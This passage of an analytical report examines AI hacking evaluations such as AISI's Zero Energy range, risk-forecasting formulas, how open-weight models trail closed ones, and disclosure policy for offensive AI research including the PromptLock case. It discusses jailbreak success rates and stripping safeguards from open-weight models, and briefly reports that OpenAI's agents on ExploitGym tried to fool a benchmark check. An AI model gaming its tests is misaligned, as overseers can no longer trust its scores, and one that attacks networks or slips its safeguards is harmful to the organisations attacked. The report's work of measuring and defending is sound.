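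Another problem with speed is that investigators often decide an attacker is an AI agent because it acts faster than a person could, as AWS did with its decoy. This method selects for fast agents, and investigators might record an agent that worked at a human pace during office hours as a person.

Victims and journalists mostly report attacks that worked. The exposed databases avoid this bias because they recorded everything the agents tried, including the four days that earned nothing.

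Researchers studying stealthy attackers need a setting where they know about every attack, including those the defenders miss. AISI knew that its basic alerting system had missed its agents only because it ran those agents itself.

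## From range results to forecasts

By late 2026, two AI models had taken over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network, without human help. Operators of real networks will want to know when criminals could do the same to theirs. The range result only partly answers this, because an attacker needs more than an agent that works well once it is inside a network.

### Five links between a test and an attack

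The attacker first needs access to a model that good, without safeguards that stop it from attacking. The attacker must then think a particular target worth the cost, gain a foothold in its network, get from there to something valuable, and finish before anyone intervenes. AISI names most of these barriers itself in the statement that Mathur quotes. If each probability assumes that the earlier links have held, the chance of a successful attack is

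access × motive × foothold × success inside × escape from detection.

Take one criminal group and one medium-sized company over one year. Every number in this table is invented.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: the group can use a model this good for attacks | 30% | 60% | 90% | 3 |
| Motive: it chooses to attack this company | 1% | 5% | 20% | 20 |
| Foothold: it gets into the network | 10% | 30% | 50% | 5 |
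| Success inside: the agent reaches its goal if nobody intervenes | 40% | 70% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Escape: it finishes before defenders stop it | 10% | 40% | 80% | 8 |

The middle values give a chance of about 0.25%, or one in 400. Using all the low values gives about one in 80,000, and using all the high values gives 6.5%.

Doubling any link doubles the forecast, so the link with the widest spread of plausible values affects the forecast most. Motive has the widest spread here, and changing it alone from low to high raises the forecast from 0.05% to 1%. Changing success inside raises it only from 0.14% to 0.32%.

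Zero Energy measures little besides an attacker's success once inside the network. That was still worth measuring because, before the test, a cautious forecaster might have put the probability of success anywhere between 1% and 90%, making it the most uncertain of the five links. The Astra models' successes ruled out the lowest estimates, at least for networks like Zero Energy. Another dozen successes on the same network would hardly change the forecast.

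The result also indirectly affects motive, because it puts a price on an attack. If a $168 run can replace weeks of skilled work, a group can afford to attack companies it used to ignore. A forecaster who updates only one link after a range result will miss this change in motive.

The ranges say little about the foothold. The Last Ones starts from access already gained, and a router fault let the models bypass Zero Energy's outer machines. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat this step separately. An attacker who can either trick an employee with a phishing message or exploit a software flaw fails only if both methods fail, so

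foothold = 1 − (1 − phishing) × (1 − flaw).

If phishing works 20% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 15% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 32% of the time, assuming the two are independent. Each forgotten server gives the attacker another way in and raises that probability.

On escape from detection, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's finding that the median human intruder in 2025 spent 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. An agent may be noticed in less than 14 days, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that current models attack noisily and are fairly easy to detect. According to Diario TI, the NCSC also warned that an alarm helps only if defenders react in time. A 15-hour attack that starts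 on a Friday evening could be over before anyone reads the alert.

### What repeated runs can show

If an agent succeeds in all of *n* independent runs on a network, its true success rate there is, with 95% confidence, above

0.05^(1/*n*).

In Zero Energy, the lower bound on the success rate is about 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs and 76% for GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 successes in a row, which would cost about $9,900 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run.

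None of this extends to other networks. Suppose an agent always beats 30% of hardened networks and never beats the rest. If AISI picked one of these networks at random and ran the agent 12 times, it would have a 30% chance of seeing 12 successes and a 70% chance of seeing 12 failures. It would learn as much from a single run. The sample size for a claim about hardened networks in general is therefore one, and one success shows only that the agent can beat more than 5% of them, with the same 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that Zero Energy was picked at random, but AISI and SpecterOps designed it by hand.

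The results so far suggest that the outcome often depends more on the network than on luck. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while the Astra models always did. When Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five hacking groups, all ten of its attacks on one network succeeded and all ten on the other failed or stalled. When results are this lopsided, one run on each of 12 networks is much more informative than 12 runs on one. The obstacle is time, since a run takes hours and Zero Energy took five months to build. Repeated runs are more useful on a range like The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview finished in some runs but not others.

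### Time horizons and their record

AISI also tracks progress with a large set of shorter hacking tasks, which cover skills such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given reliability, usually 80% in AISI's work. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to complete 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

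If horizons double every *d* months, a horizon of *h* grows after *t* months to

*h* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, a figure the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would grow in twelve months to about 45 minutes under the first estimate and 94 minutes under the second.

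Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5. On every attempt, it completed all six tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert more than eight hours. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, which should have taken 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. GPT-5.5 also beat both trends, solving five of the six tasks on every attempt and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

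This comparison somewhat exaggerates the miss. AISI fits its trend to the best models of each period, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking, so the trend line was probably above 16 minutes when that model came out. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still solve all six about one time in twenty.

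Leaving out any single model would have moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months. The estimate described the past well but failed as a forecast within about two months. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI says that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress should probably treat their trend line as a cautious estimate rather than the middle of the range.

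Trend lines are getting harder to draw because the best models solve nearly every task in AISI's set, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Without the token limit, these models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate their time horizons. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it handicaps the new ones most. AISI reported in July that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so any doubling time depends partly on the token limit the evaluator chose.

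### The Zero Energy forecast

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, solved it in every completed run.

AISI's prediction deserves some leniency because it was about the network AISI thought it had built. The router fault and the missing Windows protection made the real network easier to solve, and nobody knows whether the Astra models would have solved the intended version. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range, came out only in July, so OpenAI's models went from no success to complete success in about two months.

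A test like this gives little warning because all failures get the same score. Suppose solving a range depends on one obstacle that takes a skill level of 10 to overcome. Models with skill levels of 4, 7 and 9 would all score zero, and a model at 11 would score 100%. Skill more than doubles across the three failures, but the scores would show no trend. Counting completed steps might have revealed the trend, but Zero Energy has no planted route, so there are no steps to count.

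Graded tests avoid the problem. Irregular gave the same two models tasks at four levels of difficulty, using current real software with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and neither model solved an elite task. Irregular called the increase sharp, but it was not a jump from complete failure to complete success, and the elite tasks can still show improvement in the next model. AISI could do something similar by building easier and harder versions of the same network, or by studying how far the failed runs got.

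The NCSC's May 2025 forecasts, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, have held up better on the whole. The NCSC expected AI to increase the number of intrusions by improving familiar techniques, not by creating new kinds of attack. It also thought criminals would sell AI hacking tools as a service. Both forecasts fit what investigators have seen of ARTEX and its commercial offshoot.

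The NCSC's record on automation is less clear. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would still need to be involved. The Astra models have since carried out such an attack from inside a test network. In the known attacks on real organisations, people still chose the targets and sometimes stepped in to help. The forecast has therefore failed if it was about what AI can do, but perhaps not if it was about how attackers use it. Even a clear failure would not prove the judgement unreasonable, because "unlikely" stands for a range of probabilities on the NCSC's scale.

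### When anyone can download the model

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, more than two months after GPT-6 Astra went on the market, which was too late to warn anyone of that model's release. The results may still give early warning of an equally capable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can remove. Once such a model is released, access will no longer be much of a barrier in the chain above.

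In July 2026 AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On AISI's ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because a model that stalls partway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

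Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did well on short tasks but didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5 in The Last Ones. A run of 100 million tokens cost only $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model. Neither open-weight model's safeguards hindered it much.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, shows how much the lag depends on how it is measured. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. Opus 4.6 had averaged about 16 steps in February, so by that measure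 the lag was around five months. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the model significantly below the frontier in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

For an ordinary attacker, the gap is smaller than in these figures. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3 attacked the range with its own safeguards on. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may already be better off with the weaker open model.

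Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He bases this on a lag of four to six months. With AISI's range of four to seven months, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, between March and June. Even with the ten-month lag seen in 2025, they would match both before October.

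The date is less certain than this arithmetic makes it look. AISI measured the lag on models that predated or only matched the February 2026 frontier, and it warned that open-weight developers might not reproduce the bigger jumps that followed. Kimi K3's single completion is some evidence that they can. A lag estimated from past releases also doesn't account for the possibility that a developer could withhold its strongest model's parameters or a government could block their release.

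### From test scores to expected losses

Some researchers have tried to estimate every link at once. In the first attempts, experts translated test scores into probabilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about creating and installing malicious software, one step of a criminal attack on a large company. They told the experts that an unaided group would succeed 25% of the time. They then showed them five of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these five. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success again, assuming that the puzzle was the hardest one its AI model could solve.

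The estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole set. Only seven experts answered every question, with 15 minutes per puzzle, and the researchers excluded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each they calculated

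expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success,

where the chance of success is itself a product of the steps in the attack. Small changes add up in a formula like this. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $20 million. If AI increases the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 3%, the loss rises to $45 million, although neither change alone would look dramatic.

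Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts. AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It reduced the expected loss in the other two, including state espionage, but this seems to be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts' estimates were narrower than those for attacks without AI and excluded the rare, very expensive outcomes that raise an average.

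When human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' total for the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated total. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities. As with motive in the earlier table, no range measures them.

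Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they don't model how defenders would respond to AI. Their scale stops at a model that can solve the hardest puzzles, and leading models now solve nearly all puzzles of this kind. The formula doesn't account for the difference between a model that can solve every puzzle and one that can take over Zero Energy.

Anterola and colleagues use The Last Ones instead of puzzles. They consider it the best public measure of whether a model can carry out a long attack, though not a direct estimate of criminals' success. They also multiply the expected harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for a public paid service, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. To use invented numbers, if a model would add $2 billion of harm a year as a public paid service and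 the factor for open weights is 3, releasing its weights would add $6 billion a year. The researchers call their own values illustrative too, and say the evidence is weakest for this factor.

Even the baseline cost of cybercrime in these models is uncertain. One estimate they use puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A 1% increase would mean $5 billion on the first figure and $166 million on the second. Such models are more useful for identifying which assumption people disagree about than for producing a number. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) goes further and does not convert test results into a probability of real incidents at all, because it treats test results and incidents as separate kinds of evidence with no common scale.

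### Early warning or misdirection

Only ranges can show what an agent can do before criminals get hold of it, since reports from the field arrive after an attack. AISI's results also pointed in the right direction throughout 2026. When its forecasts were wrong, they underestimated the pace of progress, so anyone who relied on them would have prepared for a real threat, but too late. After Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. By August, criminals were using ARTEX to attack real networks, often weak ones.

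But the damage came mostly from models other than those AISI was warning about. The intruder who attacked the Korean banks mainly used a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which may be the same model, did worse than Sonnet 4.5 in The Last Ones. A forecaster waiting for a cheap model to finish the range would therefore have seen no reason for alarm, even though criminals who can pick easy victims don't need a model that can complete a 32-step attack.

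A range can also make a model look too capable. In tests by the consulting company Booz Allen, every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large, widely used piece of software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The British government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. This objection applies better to The Last Ones than to Zero Energy, which had no planted route. Booz Allen's zeros also come from a single flaw, and in September the Cairn agents exploited a previously unreported flaw on a real university network.

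Researchers cannot check forecasts against the number of AI attacks because that number is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that analysts can rarely tell with confidence from incident reports whether AI caused a trend. A rise in intrusions might come from better agents, more criminals, or better detection.

The value of a range result as a warning therefore depends on who receives it. For a bank or ministry that keeps its systems patched and monitored, cheap agents are probably only a nuisance, and Zero Energy is the best available sign of what it may face once open-weight models catch up. Such an organization has perhaps a few months to prepare. Haigh advises reviewing any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier because it is probably out of date, and that advice makes sense here. A company with an unpatched supplier portal has less to learn from Zero Energy, because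 much weaker agents can already get in.

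## Publishing results without helping attackers

Publishing a range result can warn defenders, but attackers can read it too. The experiment may also have produced something more useful to attackers than a warning, such as software that breaks into networks. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines the general problem as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, or a general idea, which may be enough for a well-prepared person.

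### What an experiment can leak

Offensive insight is anything from an experiment that would make real attacks easier. The table orders the kinds of insight from least to most usable, and its timings are rough guesses.

| What leaks | Who gains most | How soon | Can the publisher recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News that an attack is possible | Skilled groups that can work out the rest | Months | No |
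| A general strategy | Skilled groups that hadn't thought of it | Weeks to months | No |
| Records of successful runs | Attackers facing similar networks, and anyone training an attack model | Days to months | Rarely |
| Scaffolds and prompts | Less skilled attackers with access to a model | Hours to days | Rarely |
| Trained attacker agents | Groups that can't afford the training | Hours to days | Not after the first download |
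| Unpatched flaws | Anyone who can write or buy a program that exploits them | Hours to days | No, but a patch removes much of their value |

The groups that gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not to have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A research insight helps strong groups that were close to making the discovery, while code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it themselves after reading the paper.

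Even a report that only says an attack worked can help attackers. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible makes others more likely to achieve it, and AISI's Zero Energy results also gave criminals a rough idea of what a run costs. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to an idea that is already public can be harmful, because an adversary has countless options and doesn't know which to try first. A ranking of the weaknesses that AI agents exploit most reliably would help attackers choose what to try as well as helping defenders decide what to fix.

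The danger of a trained agent depends on the environment it was trained in. An attacker trained in CybORG is almost useless elsewhere, but a language model trained to type commands into real machines could at least try to attack someone's network.

Publishers can rarely withdraw this material once it is out. On 9 March 2021, a week after Microsoft patched its Exchange email software, a researcher posted code for attacking it on GitHub. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the code, but Help Net Security's *Is it OK to publish PoC exploits for vulnerabilities and patches?* reports that dozens of programs for the same attack were later available there. ARTEX also remained available after it was withdrawn.

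### The case for openness

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws, and especially the exploit code that takes advantage of them. Supporters of publication say that defenders need the details. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes exploit code as crucial for confirming that a flaw exists, ruling out false alarms and showing how serious the flaw is. Detailed records of an AI attack could similarly let a company check whether its own alarms would have gone off.

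Openness also lets outsiders check results. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that a complete attack is very easy to verify if the researchers share their code, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results, which only speed up an attack, are harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right claim. Range experiments need this scrutiny too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' headline figures overstate their defenders' effect, and readers can see this only because the paper describes each session in detail.

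The other main argument for publishing is that attackers would find out anyway. GreyNoise, a company that monitors hostile internet traffic, recorded 104 surges of activity aimed at particular vendors' network equipment over 103 days. In GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops*, 68 of these surges came before the vendor disclosed a flaw, by a median of 11 days. But GreyNoise matched surges to flaws by vendor, so some attackers may have been looking for a different flaw.

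This argument appears to be getting stronger, according to figures from the security company Mandiant cited in ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve*. On average, the first known attack on a flaw came 63 days after disclosure in 2018–2019, but about seven days before disclosure by 2025. When an attack comes before disclosure, secrecy has not stopped the first attacker, although it may still stop the many who would copy a published method.

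Most researchers have settled on a compromise in which whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker first and publishes after allowing reasonable time for a patch. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a post from the Austrian university JKU, describes this as the majority view.

### What happened after researchers published attack code

The case for restraint is that published exploit code helps people who couldn't have written it, before most organisations have installed the patch. *A note on security disclosures* (Martin, 2000) linked releases of exploit code to later attacks on websites. In 2016, criminals added code published by the security firm Theori to Neutrino, a package of ready-made attacks (Bonderud, 2016). Microsoft had already patched the flaw, so the criminals were relying on people who hadn't updated.

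The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) measured the effects of releasing exploit code early, using data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 for others, although supporters of early release had hoped it would speed up repairs. Organisations also waited longer for detection signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise an attack.

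Of all the flaws in the study, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% were under attack and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3/6.5) and only 2.6% of the rest (2.4/93.5), a nearly eightfold difference. But about 65% of the exploited flaws had no public code. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* points out that many attacks don't need public exploit code.

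These are correlations. A serious flaw in popular software attracts both researchers and criminals, and researchers may write code because attacks have already started. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* also suggests that published code may help security companies write signatures, so that they detect more attacks even if no more occur. That explanation fits poorly with the finding that signatures came later when code came out early.

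*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with those disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but it didn't change their total volume. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, add that the attacks ended sooner. The timing still matters because an early attack is more likely to reach a system before its owner has patched it.

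How long researchers should wait before publishing depends on how quickly the affected organisations patch. According to the Cyentia Institute, organisations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft software in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. Publishing 90 days after a patch would therefore probably be safe for most Microsoft users but leave most SAP users exposed.

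### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake text in bulk. It released the model in stages, a practice taken from software security. Critics also drew on arguments from that field, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that a partial release was futile.

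Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments are weaker for AI. A software patch is usually cheap and fixes the problem completely, whereas AI misuse often exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They compare this with 2003 research showing how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which is expensive in a large building.

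Attacks by AI agents seem to fall in between. If an agent exploits an unknown flaw, the software's maker can patch it for everyone. If it succeeds by trying stolen passwords at thousands of companies, each company has to improve its own logins. Publishing a better scaffold for the password attack would therefore mostly help attackers, since defenders already know what to do.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing a discovery matters less if attackers would have made it themselves, but they reject the excuse that another research group would soon have published it. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten groups could each publish an attack tool because they expect the other nine to do so, and none would feel responsible for the tool's spread.

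### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The program used an open-weight language model to write new attack code each time it ran.

Md Raz and colleagues at New York University (NYU) built PromptLock as a prototype and uploaded it during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they hadn't clearly marked it as academic work. ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

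The university and ESET describe the mix-up differently. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned two days after its announcement that PromptLock "was not actual malware", and iTnews reports that ESET had attributed it to malicious actors. But ESET (2025) already called PromptLock a proof of concept in a press release dated 27 August, and ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) adds that nobody had seen it in an attack. ESET had missed the program's academic origin but hadn't claimed that criminals were using it. Raz told CyberScoop that much of the press coverage nevertheless presented PromptLock as a threat in circulation.

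In an update on 3 September, ESET acknowledged the NYU study but stood by its description of the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That may be right about the software, but PromptLock is not evidence of criminal activity. Anthropic had provided better evidence in August, when it disclosed that a criminal had used Claude in thefts and extortion against at least 17 organisations.

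NYU's *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) states that "no usable ransomware samples were released", which is also open to question because samples were on VirusTotal. The statement can still be true if, as NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* maintains, the program doesn't work outside the laboratory. It also couldn't spread through a network or gain extra privileges. But outsiders obtained the program before the team had decided to release anything, so a policy that covered only publication would not have covered this leak.

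Defenders benefited somewhat. Splunk built detection material around PromptLock, including an *Analytics Story*. ESET published digital fingerprints of seven sample files, though these identify only exact copies. The NYU team suggested monitoring access to sensitive files, planting fake files as traps and controlling which programs can contact a language model. Raz told CyberScoop that the attention was useful because it got people discussing defences.

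Attackers may have benefited as well. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* predicted that the study would inspire imitators, while Raz thought that criminals were probably already building similar tools. To avoid helping them, the team withheld scripts, requests to the model and records of the program's behaviour. The drawback was that defenders might have used those records to recognise the next program of this kind. Clearly labelling the uploaded file would have had no drawback and would probably have prevented most of the confusion.

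### What publishers hold back now

Irregular publishes scores but leaves out technical details of the flaws that models find in its tests, because some may still be present in systems that people use. It reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a database, a browser and a mobile phone. It also disclosed that the browser test ran with a major protection switched off, so the flaw alone wouldn't normally give an attacker control of the computer. Readers can use this information to judge roughly how serious the findings are, but not to verify them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the makers, and could let outsiders check its work by releasing the details once the flaws are patched.

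OpenAI restricts who can use a model rather than how a test is described. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This mainly hurts legitimate defenders without access. OpenAI also warns that its safety checks may interrupt harmless work, including defensive security work.

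In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten tricks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

This probably overstates the danger, since OpenAI also monitors accounts and one answer is rarely a whole attack. But refusals don't help if someone steals the model and retrains it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore also describes stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved versions.

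Restricting access mainly gives defenders more time. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). If open-weight models match Astra during 2027, as Haigh expects, vetting will have given defenders perhaps a year at most.

In the most secretive recent case, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they said that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses. This let organisations know what to switch to without revealing how to exploit the weaknesses.

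Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk. In December the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, and outsiders must take the companies' word for both the findings and the urgency.

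Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide a secret may conclude that it is valuable. The December announcement has this drawback because it reveals to other researchers that there is something to find. But saying nothing would have given organisations less reason to hurry. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios, which describes the dilemma as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI.

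How long the secret will last depends on how quickly others can find it. If the chance of an adversary doing so in any month is *r*, the chance that the secret survives *m* months is

(1 − *r*)^*m*.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, about seven months after the announcement. The secret would have a 70% chance of lasting that long if *r* were 5%, but only a 21% chance if *r* were 20%. Nobody knows the true figure, but the two companies' separate discoveries suggest that it isn't tiny for anyone with a comparable model, although the companies haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses.

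The companies also argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research. Their argument is a decent reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but someone could still steal what they find.

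Researchers who release attack scaffolds with their papers hold back the least. Others can then repeat the experiment, try a new model or find mistakes, which none of the restricted approaches fully allows. But there is no patch against a general-purpose scaffold, and a licence that forbids misuse won't stop a criminal. A middle course is to share the scaffold on request. Grover's developers did this in 2019 with their model, which wrote fake news articles. They gave the larger versions to researchers who emailed, then made them public several months later.

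### When the answers leak

Publication can also spoil the test, because a published range and its solution may end up in models' training data. Agents with internet access can also look up the solution during the test, as the team of agents in Dante did. Disconnecting the range from the internet prevents these lookups but doesn't erase what a model has already memorised.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the tasks and can solve a share *s* of the others through skill. Its score will be

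*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

With an *m* of 30% and an *s* of 40%, the model scores 58%. An evaluator who took that score as a measure of the model's skill would overestimate that skill by almost half.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a private test set of 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of its advantage. It also found and exploited two unreported flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers.

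Irregular tests models on current software without planted flaws so that the answers aren't already published. But a model that succeeds may find a real flaw, which Irregular can't safely publish until there is a patch. After publication, the task may be useless for testing newer models, so tests of this kind need constant replacement.

Keeping a range private protects it for longer, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's account of how hard and realistic it was. Evaluators could build two similar ranges, publish one and keep the other private. If new models did much better on the public range, while older models had done equally well on both, memorised solutions would be a likely reason. Designers should also be careful about publishing how they score a test, since OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym had read the benchmark's paper and tried to fool a check that it had led them to expect.

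### When each policy works best

Publishing everything, including code, makes sense when an attack works only in a simulator or when most users have already installed the fix. It also makes sense when attackers already have the method and defenders don't, because secrecy then helps only the attackers. Researchers who publish for this last reason should have evidence that attackers have the method, such as attacks already under way.

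When a flaw has no patch yet but the vendor can produce one in weeks, it is better to follow Irregular's approach of publishing the score and a general description now and the details later. This works best if the release date for the details is fixed, because the vendor then has a reason to hurry and outsiders can eventually check the result. If customers install patches slowly, the date should be later.

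Vetted access suits a model or scaffold that helps both attackers and defenders and that its owner can keep on its own computers. It works only if the owner admits enough defenders, including small organisations, and reliably refuses attackers. Once an equally good open-weight version is available, the restrictions mostly inconvenience defenders.

Withholding the method altogether is justified when an attack could do great harm, a fix will take many months and few others are likely to find the same method soon. Even then, the publisher should tell the people who can fix the problem and have independent experts check the finding in confidence. If others look likely to rediscover the method within weeks, the publisher should put most of its effort into getting defences installed, because the method won't stay secret long enough to protect anyone who delays installing them.

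Evaluators who want to reuse a range should publish their methods, budgets and results but keep the network and its solution private. Once every new model can solve the range, it is little use as a test, and publishing it would let others check the old results. Ranges that attackers could use to train better agents should stay private even then.
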